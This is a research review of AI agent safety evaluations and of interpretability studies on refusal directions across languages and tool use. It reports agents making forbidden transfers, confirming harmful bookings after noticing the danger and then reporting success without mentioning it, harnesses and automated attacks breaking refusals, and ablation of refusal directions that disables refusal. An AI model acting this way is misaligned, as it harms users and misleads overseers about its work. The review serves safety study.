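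Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its text-only replies. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of runs with the plainest requests and in 85% of runs where the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. With tools, Mistral 7B did so in 0% and 76% of these runs, respectively. Mistral also gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only runs, depending on the type of request, although the paper's summary reports perfect compliance in chat for both models.

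Llama's violations fell to 12% when the request described an emergency, so pressure does not explain them. The results may differ from chat because only a model with tools has to choose between completing the task and obeying the rule. Without tools, it cannot complete the task whether or not it cites the rule. The study covers one task and two older models, so it cannot show how common such violations are.

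*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer agents on a subtler problem. The agents handle email and bookings on a computer, and the harm becomes apparent only when they combine facts from different screens. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. According to her record, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session page lists the tub at 40 °C. In a harmless version, the tub is at 32 °C, and in a third version the user points out the conflict. Server logs record which booking the agent confirmed, so the test doesn't need a judge model.

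| Agent | Harmful action, conflict only on screen | Harmful action, user states the conflict | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
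| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |

Claude and GPT models rarely did harm, but some of them completed little of anything. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks, so its harm rate of 0.2% is almost no evidence about its judgement. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort are more impressive, because both completed about four fifths of the harmless tasks.

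The other models often failed to act on harms they could recognise. When Zhou and colleagues showed reasoning models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, they went ahead with 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, including many for which they had answered "stop". Some noted the conflict in their reasoning, confirmed the booking anyway, and then reported success without mentioning the conflict.

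The same warning also worked much better in the user's instructions than on the screen. Without reasoning, one DeepSeek model took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the warning was in an email on the screen, but in 8% when it was in the user's instructions. The rate was 14% when the user's instructions quoted the email, so where the warning appeared mattered more than who had written it. Telling the agent to check the screen for dangers helped less than putting the warning in the instructions. An agent may therefore respect a safety limit that the user mentions but overlook the same limit in the documents it reads for the task.

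### Harmful requests to the newest agents

How often a model gives harmful answers can depend on the harness it runs in. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both on their own and in five harnesses designed for scientific work. They counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests on its own, but on 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses. In a fourth, STELLA, it did no worse than on its own.

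GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four models, did not become less safe in any harness when requests were direct, but it did when an automated attacker kept rewriting each request in response to the model's replies. These attacks succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6 Luna without a harness and on 8% to 30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness causes the change, and they ran the automated attacks only once.

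Tests that examine a single decision can miss such failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two tests of six models. In the first, each model continues a prepared agent session from a point where an unsafe tool call is possible, and the models complied with the harmful request in 0% to 7.3% of cases. In the second, another model interacts with the agent throughout the session, and the rates rose to between 14.5% and 47.0%. Kimi K2.6 went from 0% to 23.3%, so a perfect score on the first test did not guarantee safety on the second. Because the interactive test gives an agent more chances to fail, the two sets of rates do not measure the same thing.

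An agent may also refuse an unsafe task at first and complete it later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents over many steps, found that this was rare in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of the unsafe tasks, but it refused 17% of the harmless ones.

Agents seem better at choosing a safe method than at stopping. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks that an agent can complete safely and on tasks that it cannot safely complete as requested. All 20 did worse on the second kind. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the tasks that could be completed safely and in 27% to 40% of those that could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of unsafe actions, at 16.9%.

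The worst results for recent models come from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), in which coding agents control robot arms. None of the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful, such as to write a prohibited slogan. Between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome. Some runs hid the harmful instructions in emails or other material, so these rates do not measure refusal of direct requests alone.

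More reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes in this test, from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort. But in the booking tasks, reasoning roughly halved the rate of harmful actions for several open models. Reasoning can help an agent detect a danger, but it can also help the agent complete a harmful task it would have attempted anyway. The percentages for the robot arms are consistent with only about 35 runs per setting, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

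### Agent set-ups that did not weaken safety

Some evidence points against a general decline. A preliminary audit tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against parts of their developers' published rules, with another model trying to provoke violations. Giving the models a coding role, with a command line and files, lowered the share of conversations flagged as possible violations from 36% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also committed no violations as an agent on a simulated social network, even when the other model tried to manipulate it over several exchanges.

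This audit was small, with 39 conversations in each half of the coding comparison and only eight rules on the social network. The rules came from areas where Sonnet 4.5 was already strong, which left little room to detect a decline. The original conversations could also include tool calls, so the coding comparison compared two kinds of agent rather than an agent with a chat. The chemistry results for STELLA are firmer evidence that a harness need not weaken safety, because they compare each model with and without the harness. On direct requests, none of the four GPT models became less safe in STELLA, but three became far easier for the automated attacker to break.

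## When a model answers a harmful request in another language, has it failed to recognise the harm?

In a few languages, the model probably has failed to recognise the harm. In many others, its activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests even when it answers both, so the failure seems to lie between recognising the harm and refusing. A model that doesn't recognise the harm has to learn more of the language, but one that recognises it and still answers may need only a small adjustment. Researchers need access to a model's activations to tell the two failures apart, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the findings may not hold for the newest proprietary models.

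### How researchers find and test a direction

At each layer, a model represents the text it is reading as lists of several thousand numbers. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction in this space, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at a chosen layer and place in the text, and average each set. The direction v runs from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to a length of 1:

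v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is an average and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A new request x, with activations h(x), then gets a score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The score measures how far along the line the request lies. If harmful requests nearly always score higher than harmless ones, the AUC is close to 1.

A high AUC shows that the activations differ, but not that the difference affects what the model does. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model is running. In ablation, they subtract their component along v and check whether the model stops refusing. In steering, they add a multiple of v and check whether the model starts refusing.

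Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction for each combination of layer and text position, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

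### More than one direction

Later studies found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation instead of averaging to search for directions that control refusal. It found several that do so independently of one another, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how safety training shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. It found one dominant direction, which was strengthened or weakened by smaller ones linked to features such as role play and hypothetical stories.

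*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A single direction can therefore be useful for controlling refusal even if it does not fully represent it.

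In English, a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. The difference between its average activations on the two sets of requests therefore reflects both how harmful the requests are and whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues call this difference a refusal direction, while some later studies call a direction built in the same way a harmfulness direction.

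*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising harm from refusing, using a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method takes a harmfulness direction from the model's activations at the end of the user's request, and a refusal direction from its activations at the formatting markers that follow, just before the reply begins. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are similar in the middle layers but nearly perpendicular in some late layers. The paper reports the same kind of separation in five model families.

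A model can recognise that a request is harmful without preparing to refuse it. Chua and colleagues found this pattern in successful role-play jailbreaks. Disguising requests as code instead weakened the signals of both harm and refusal, although the harm signal reappeared once the model was writing its answer.

### Directions taken from other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language controls refusal in others. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. Removing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, usually bringing compliance close to 90% or higher. Directions from different languages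 were also roughly parallel.

The three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered its compliance in Yoruba only to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after she removed a direction taken from each language.

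| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. The results support this for Bashkir and Tajik requests, where removing either direction never noticeably raised compliance, and removing the Bashkir direction lowered it. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so it must overlap with whatever controls refusal in those languages.

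The weak results may partly reflect how rarely the model refuses in Bashkir and Tajik, which leaves little refusal to remove and few refused requests from which to estimate a direction. Adding the English direction roughly halved compliance, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse many requests in these languages. The test covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

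The refusal mechanism seems to work across languages, yet it often stays inactive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor recognition of harm. In other languages, harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters than in English, and the harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two clusters. However, their own figures do not fully fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters were further apart in Yoruba than in German by a standard measure (0.32 against 0.22), even though the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

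### Registering harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models answer harmful requests in other languages because they fail to recognise the harm. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource, and six that each make up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource.

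On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

The researchers then built one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in every one, even where a model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

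A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well and still answer most of the harmful ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the model's harm scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that harmless requests average 0, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 3.

| | Average harmful score | Threshold | AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
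|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 3 | above 0.99 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Another language | 2.8 | 3 | 0.98 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Same language, lower threshold | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 92% | 8% |

In the second language, the average harmful request falls just below the threshold, so the model answers more than half of them. AUC hardly changes because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It depends only on the gap d between the two averages and equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its average. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 restores most refusals without changing what the model represents, but the model then refuses 8% of harmless requests.

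Aziz and colleagues counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so, as in Dahir's Somali test, not every non-refusal is a harmful answer. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its behaviour there shows no sign that it tells them apart, though its activations may still distinguish them.

### A weak link to English in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, seem to find the opposite. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected and versions that those speakers had adapted to local culture. For each language, they measured how much the shift from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one reproduced the same shift in English. At 100%, the harmful prompts lie as far from the harmless ones along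 the English direction as they do in English, while a negative value means that they lie on the opposite side of the harmless ones from where they lie in English.

For literal translations, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, at 27%. Adapting the prompts to local culture changed little.

The percentage can be low even when AUC is high, because the percentage depends on the distance between two averages, while AUC depends on that distance relative to the spread of the scores. In the invented example, the second language reproduces 2.8/5, or 56%, of the English shift. Suppose instead that its scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 and its harmful requests averaged 0.4. It would then reproduce only 8% of the English shift, yet AUC would still be above 0.99. The activations would separate harmful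 from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the model would refuse almost none of the harmful ones.

The negative figures are harder to reconcile with the AUC results. A negative figure means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, which should normally put AUC below 0.5. Llama's figure in Amharic is −7%, but Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above chance for the same model and language.

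The choice of prompts may explain this. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different datasets in different languages, including a collection of parallel English and Twi text, so the shifts they measured reflect differences in topic and style as well as harm. Oppong and colleagues also measured every model at layer 16, whereas Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 10 in Llama. Ivanova found that the layer matters. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one in layers later than those she used for English, and the Tajik direction was most similar in earlier layers.

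Despite their titles, the two papers offer similar explanations. Oppong and colleagues also suspect that models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They cite the almost identical shifts that literal and culturally adapted prompts produce within each language. However, both shifts are measured from the same average of harmless prompts, so they could look alike only because those prompts come from a different source. The study also made no interventions, so it cannot show what causes a refusal.

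### Harmless requests that look harmful

A stronger objection to Aziz and colleagues is that their harmless requests are ordinary instructions with little resemblance to the harmful ones, so a score could separate the two sets by topic or phrasing without capturing harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on a similar collection.

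Classifiers were trained on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B and tested in nine other languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions in one test and resembled harmful requests in the other. For example, one might ask how to kill a computer process. The table shows the AUC for six of the languages.

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
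| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. With bell curves like those in the invented example, an AUC of 0.56 means that the averages are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the model would refuse 54% of harmful requests and 46% of harmless ones, and no other threshold would do much better. The high AUC for Amharic in the first column is therefore weak evidence that the model can recognise harm.

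Translation errors could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, which did worst in Amharic, and one wrong word can erase the difference between a harmless prompt and a harmful one. However, AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese, although translation quality, measured by translating the prompts back into English, was about the same in both. Models also split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, which may weaken the signal, but nine languages were too few to separate this effect from that of a shortage of training text.

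The classifiers were trained only on English, so their failure in Amharic does not prove that the model has no representation of harm in that language. The model might represent harm differently in each language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) allowed for this by training a separate classifier for each of 18 languages. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 385 pairs of prompts that differed only in the harmful phrase.

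AUC was at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group, including in Swahili, where the English-trained classifier had reached only 0.79. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the harm registers too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal, while in the lowest-resource languages the representation of harm itself breaks down.

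The part of activation space that represents harm also differed between languages. The angle from English was 40 to 65 degrees even for high-resource languages, and 85 to 90 degrees for the rarest, which means almost no overlap. This may be why a classifier trained on English performs so much worse in Swahili.

Their pairs are easier to separate than the prompts in Balani and Panda's harder test. In one pair, a letter "inciting violence" becomes a letter "encouraging peace", so a classifier could succeed just by detecting hostile words. The high AUC in the middle group is therefore only moderate evidence that the model recognises harm, but the near-chance results in Yoruba and Zulu are more striking because the task was easy.

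### Restoring refusals without retraining

If harm is present in the activations but scores too low, resetting a threshold may be enough. Aziz and colleagues tested a repair on this principle that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has two parts:

- A small classifier decides whether a request is harmful. It describes each request by ten numbers, which record its position relative to the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages. The researchers fitted it on requests in those languages, with or without 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, which mainly serve to set the threshold.
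- Conditional steering then acts on the decision. If the classifier labels the request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction, by an amount based on the range of scores in high-resource languages. If the label is harmless, it removes the direction, which makes over-refusal less likely.

The table shows refusal rates averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that the researchers adapted to the same data, including the target-language examples.

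| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Classifier and steering, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Classifier and steering, with 64 target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The last column measures how selectively a model refuses. By this measure, CAST did no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer did much worse because it made them refuse so many harmless requests. The new method made the models refuse more harmful requests and only slightly more harmless ones. It slowed the models by about 2% or less, and their scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed.

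The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, the repair made the model worse, reducing the difference between its refusal rates from 26.6 points to 19.0. The classifier probably labelled many harmful requests as harmless, and the method then removed the direction that could have led to a refusal. With the examples, the difference rose to 41.5 points.

Even with the examples, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests, but the reasons differed between them. In Gemma, 94% of these failures were classifier errors, so a better classifier could prevent most of them. In Qwen, 68% occurred after the classifier had correctly labelled the request and the method had added the direction. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of the total after steering. Some of these replies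 may be garbled text, which the judge counts as non-refusals, but even then, recognising the harm and steering towards refusal did not produce a refusal.

The researchers also tried the intervention on prompts with local content in standard and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. They report results only for harmful prompts, so the figures do not show how many harmless ones the models would have refused.

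### Does the model use what a classifier can read?

A classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use in its decision. Activations encode many properties of a text, including its topic, tone and length, and any of these may correlate with harm. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt and could tell them apart from the first layer onwards. But a direction that predicted whether the model would refuse did not reach an AUC of 0.95 until layer 31, so the separation between prompts cannot alone explain why the model refuses.

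Aziz and colleagues have better evidence than separation alone, because they also changed the activations and saw refusals disappear or return. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but not that the model had recognised the harm in the requests it originally answered. Steering can make a model refuse to discuss yoga, so a refusal after steering need not reflect any judgement about the request. In the repair, the classifier uses labelled examples to classify requests as harmful, and steering then makes the model refuse them.

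A more direct test would start with two requests in the same low-resource language that differ only in whether they are harmful. Researchers could copy the part of the activations thought to represent harm from the harmful request into the harmless one. If the model represents harm there and uses that representation, it should become more likely to refuse the harmless request, as it would in English. The reverse swap should make it less likely to refuse the harmful request. Oppong and colleagues call for such experiments, but none of these studies of low-resource languages reports one.

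## Does the same internal mechanism govern refusing in words and refusing to act?

In open models, refusing in words and refusing to act partly share an internal mechanism, to a degree that varies by model. Models with tools still represent harmful requests as harmful, and the activations that accompany refusal in chat also influence whether they make a tool call. But when those activations are restored to their chat level, the models usually still make most of the unsafe calls.

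Three explanations could account for a model refusing less when it has tools. Suppose, as in the invented example in the previous section, that a model gives each request a harm score and refuses anything above 3. In chat, one request scores 4 and the model refuses it. With tools, the model carries out the same request.

- **Weaker signal:** the score has dropped to 2, and the threshold is still 3.
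- **Higher threshold:** the score is still 4, but with tools the model refuses only above 5.
- **Separate mechanisms:** the decision to call a tool depends on something other than this score.

Refusal rates cannot distinguish these three explanations, because all of them lead to the same behaviour, but interventions on the model's activations might. If the signal is weaker, restoring it to its chat level should bring the refusal back. If the threshold is higher, the model should refuse only when the signal is raised above that level. If the mechanisms are separate, changing the one that controls refusal in words should have little effect on tool calls.

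### Harm still registers when tools are present

Rodríguez and colleagues computed two harm directions for each of their eight models, one from requests in plain chat and one from the same requests with tools and an instruction to use them. They then used each direction to score requests in the other format. The chat directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91 when tools were present, and the tool directions did so with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.94 in plain chat. The models therefore still encode information about whether a request is harmful when tools are present.

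The researchers next compared each request's harm score with how often models refused it. In chat, models refused most harmful requests almost regardless of the score, but with tools they rarely refused low-scoring requests and refused far more often at higher scores. The difference was largest for the lowest-scoring third of requests, which models refused 43 to 98 percentage points more often in chat.

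Scores were also lower with tools for at least 81% of requests in seven of the models. The shift along the harm direction was no larger than the shift along a typical random direction, so tools seem to change the activations in general rather than suppress the harm signal in particular. A general shift could still push some requests below the threshold, but it cannot fully explain the drop in refusals, because the models refused less with tools even when the scores were equal.

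For five of the eight models, that comparison shows that the threshold is higher with tools but not by how much, because these models refused so much in chat that their chat threshold lay below the score of every harmful request. Equal scores may also not mean equal harm in the two formats, since the harm directions differ. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical, ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same format had a similarity of 0.94 or above.

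### Partly different neurons

Different directions could still come from the same parts of the model. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues examined individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations in proportion to how active it is. For each neuron in four late layers, they measured how much further it pushed the activations along a shared harm direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They did this separately for chat and tools, then selected the neurons with the largest differences between the two, forming one group that contributed more with tools and another that contributed more in chat.

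The researchers switched off each group by fixing its neurons at their average activity for harmless requests, then measured how much the final harm score fell on requests they had not used to choose the neurons. In seven of the eight models, with groups of 800 neurons or more, each group had a larger effect in its own format (tool use or chat). Each group also had a larger effect than a random group matched for layer and size of contribution. The difference on the tool side was modest in Qwen3-8B, at 0.31 standard deviations for the largest groups, and much larger in Llama-3.1-70B, at 1.58.

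The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. The pattern was also inconsistent in attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In 8 of 28 comparisons within the other seven models, the heads chosen for one format mattered more in the other format.

This is evidence that partly different neurons help represent harm in the two formats. It does not show that different neurons control whether the model refuses, because the experiment measured the harm score and not the model's behaviour. A large difference between the harm directions also did not always come with a large loss of refusals. The directions were about equally dissimilar in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine 0.22) and Gemma-4-12B (cosine 0.25), but Llama lost most of its refusals with tools, while Gemma kept most.

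Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both formats and removed more and more of its refusal direction. Wherever refusal broke down in both formats, it did so after less of the direction was removed with tools than in chat. An automated search for added text that would make the model comply also broke tool refusals more often. Within the same number of steps, it defeated all of Llama-3.1-70B's tool refusals and none of its chat refusals. The gap was much smaller for Ministral-3-8B, at 100% and 92%. The search covered only 8 to 12 requests per model and aimed for a different output in each format.

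Either a higher threshold or a weaker signal would produce this fragility, because a refusal is easy to undo when the signal only just clears the threshold.

### Restoring the signal from chat

Gupta and colleagues tested the weaker-signal explanation more directly. For each of five models, they computed a direction from harmful and harmless chat requests and checked whether it controlled refusal in chat. They then gave the models harmful requests with tools available, replaced the activation along this direction with its value from the matching chat request, and counted how many unsafe tool calls this prevented.

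| Model | Harmful chat requests refused, before and after removing the direction | Similarity of chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls that disappeared when the signal was restored | Part of these where the model called no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 0.74 | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 0.77 | 20% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 0.39 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 0.80 | 90% | 87% |
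| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 0.21 | 13% | 9% |

(The last two columns are both shares of all unsafe calls.)

The results in the first column only partly reproduce the finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction stops a model from refusing. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Adding the direction made Qwen refuse 33% of harmless chat requests and Llama 24%, but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma.

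The mixed results may be due to how the directions were chosen. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where the average activations for harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, so all five directions came from late in the network. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction that controlled refusal best, and required that removing it barely change the model's replies to harmless requests. Of the five directions, only Command R's passed that check. The other models may still have a single refusal direction, but the mixed results make it less certain what the directions found in Qwen and Gemma represent.

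With tools present, activation along the direction fell in every model except Llama. Lower activation also predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. However, between 73% and 100% of the calls these models made on harmful requests were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call.

If a weaker signal were the main cause of the unsafe calls, restoring it should have prevented most of them. It did so only in Gemma, which had made just 39 or so before the intervention. In Llama, the signal had not fallen on average, so there was little to restore, and its unsafe calls need another explanation. Gupta and colleagues caution that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or positions in the text, which their intervention did not change. This possibility weakens the evidence against a reduced signal as the main cause.

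In most cases where a call disappeared, the model called no tool at all. This could be refusal or a general reluctance to use tools. The experiment used only harmful requests, so its results cannot distinguish the two.

One steering experiment measured both unsafe and harmless tool calls. In Mistral and Llama, steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine tenths of harmless calls. Milder steering in Mistral cut the rate of unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. In Qwen, the strongest steering that still gave coherent text lowered unsafe calls from 54% to 24% and harmless tool use from 66% to 48%. But whenever a steered model still called tools on more than a tenth of the harmful requests, over half of those calls were unsafe. The steering direction seems to have more effect on whether the model acts than on which action it chooses.

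Results for Llama-3.1-70B hint that refusing in words and refusing to act may rely on more separate mechanisms. Removing the direction lowered the model's refusals in chat, but its unsafe tool calls also fell, from 45% to 36% of requests. Unsafe calls would be expected to rise, as they did for Command R, from 12% to 18%. Llama's chat and tool directions were also the least alike of the five, with a similarity of 0.21. Rodríguez and colleagues measured a close value, 0.26, for the same model with different requests.

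### Steering with a direction learned from written refusals

Both studies relied mainly on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, whereas Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, started from refusals themselves. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetches a web page. The user supplied an address and a harmful request to carry out using the page, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page.

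Whether a model fetches the page depends on more than the topic of the request. When the researchers replaced parts of 147 harmful requests with neutral wording, changing the requested action altered the average call rate by 19 points, while changing the topic altered it by 8. When they kept the topic and address but gave the request a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time.

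To test whether written refusal influences the decision to call the tool, the researchers removed the tool and computed a direction from the difference between refusals on safety grounds and compliant answers. They then restored the tool and compared steering along that direction with equally strong steering along a random one. Relative to the random direction, the refusal direction lowered the call rate on harmful requests by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. Results from the other three models were uninformative, either because the random direction had already pushed the call rate to its limit or because the model hardly ever fetched a page.

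Something learned only from text therefore influences tool calls in at least four models. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model. Qwen's result shows that even the sign of the effect can vary.

Mistral-Nemo responded most strongly to steering, but its words and actions also disagreed most often. It wrote a refusal in 47% of the turns in which it made a harmful call, compared with 34% across all seven models. Such contradictions do not prove that separate mechanisms produce the text and the call, because Mistral-Nemo shows that the two can disagree often and still share a strong internal influence.

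Fetching a page is a mild action, however. It harms nobody by itself, and a model can still decline to help after reading the page. The result may not hold for actions such as making payments or deleting files.

### Which explanation fits best?

The best support for the weaker-signal explanation comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied the structured format of tool descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching from plain text to that format shifted the model's internal representation of harmful requests away from refusal at every layer. When the researchers counteracted this shift without changing the prompt, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%. A stronger correction mostly produced invalid output. The recovery was much larger than Gupta and colleagues achieved in most models, perhaps because it reversed a change caused by the format rather than trying to restore a single value from chat.

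A weaker signal also explains the drop in activation in four of Gupta and colleagues' five models. It does not explain the result for Llama-3.1-70B, where activation did not drop, or the lower refusal rate at equal harm scores.

A higher threshold explains those equal-score results, and why harm information survives even though the models make so many unsafe calls. It would also explain why restoring the chat signal often fails to stop the calls while stronger steering succeeds. But it explains little about what sets the threshold, and it cannot explain why steering had opposite effects on calls in different models.

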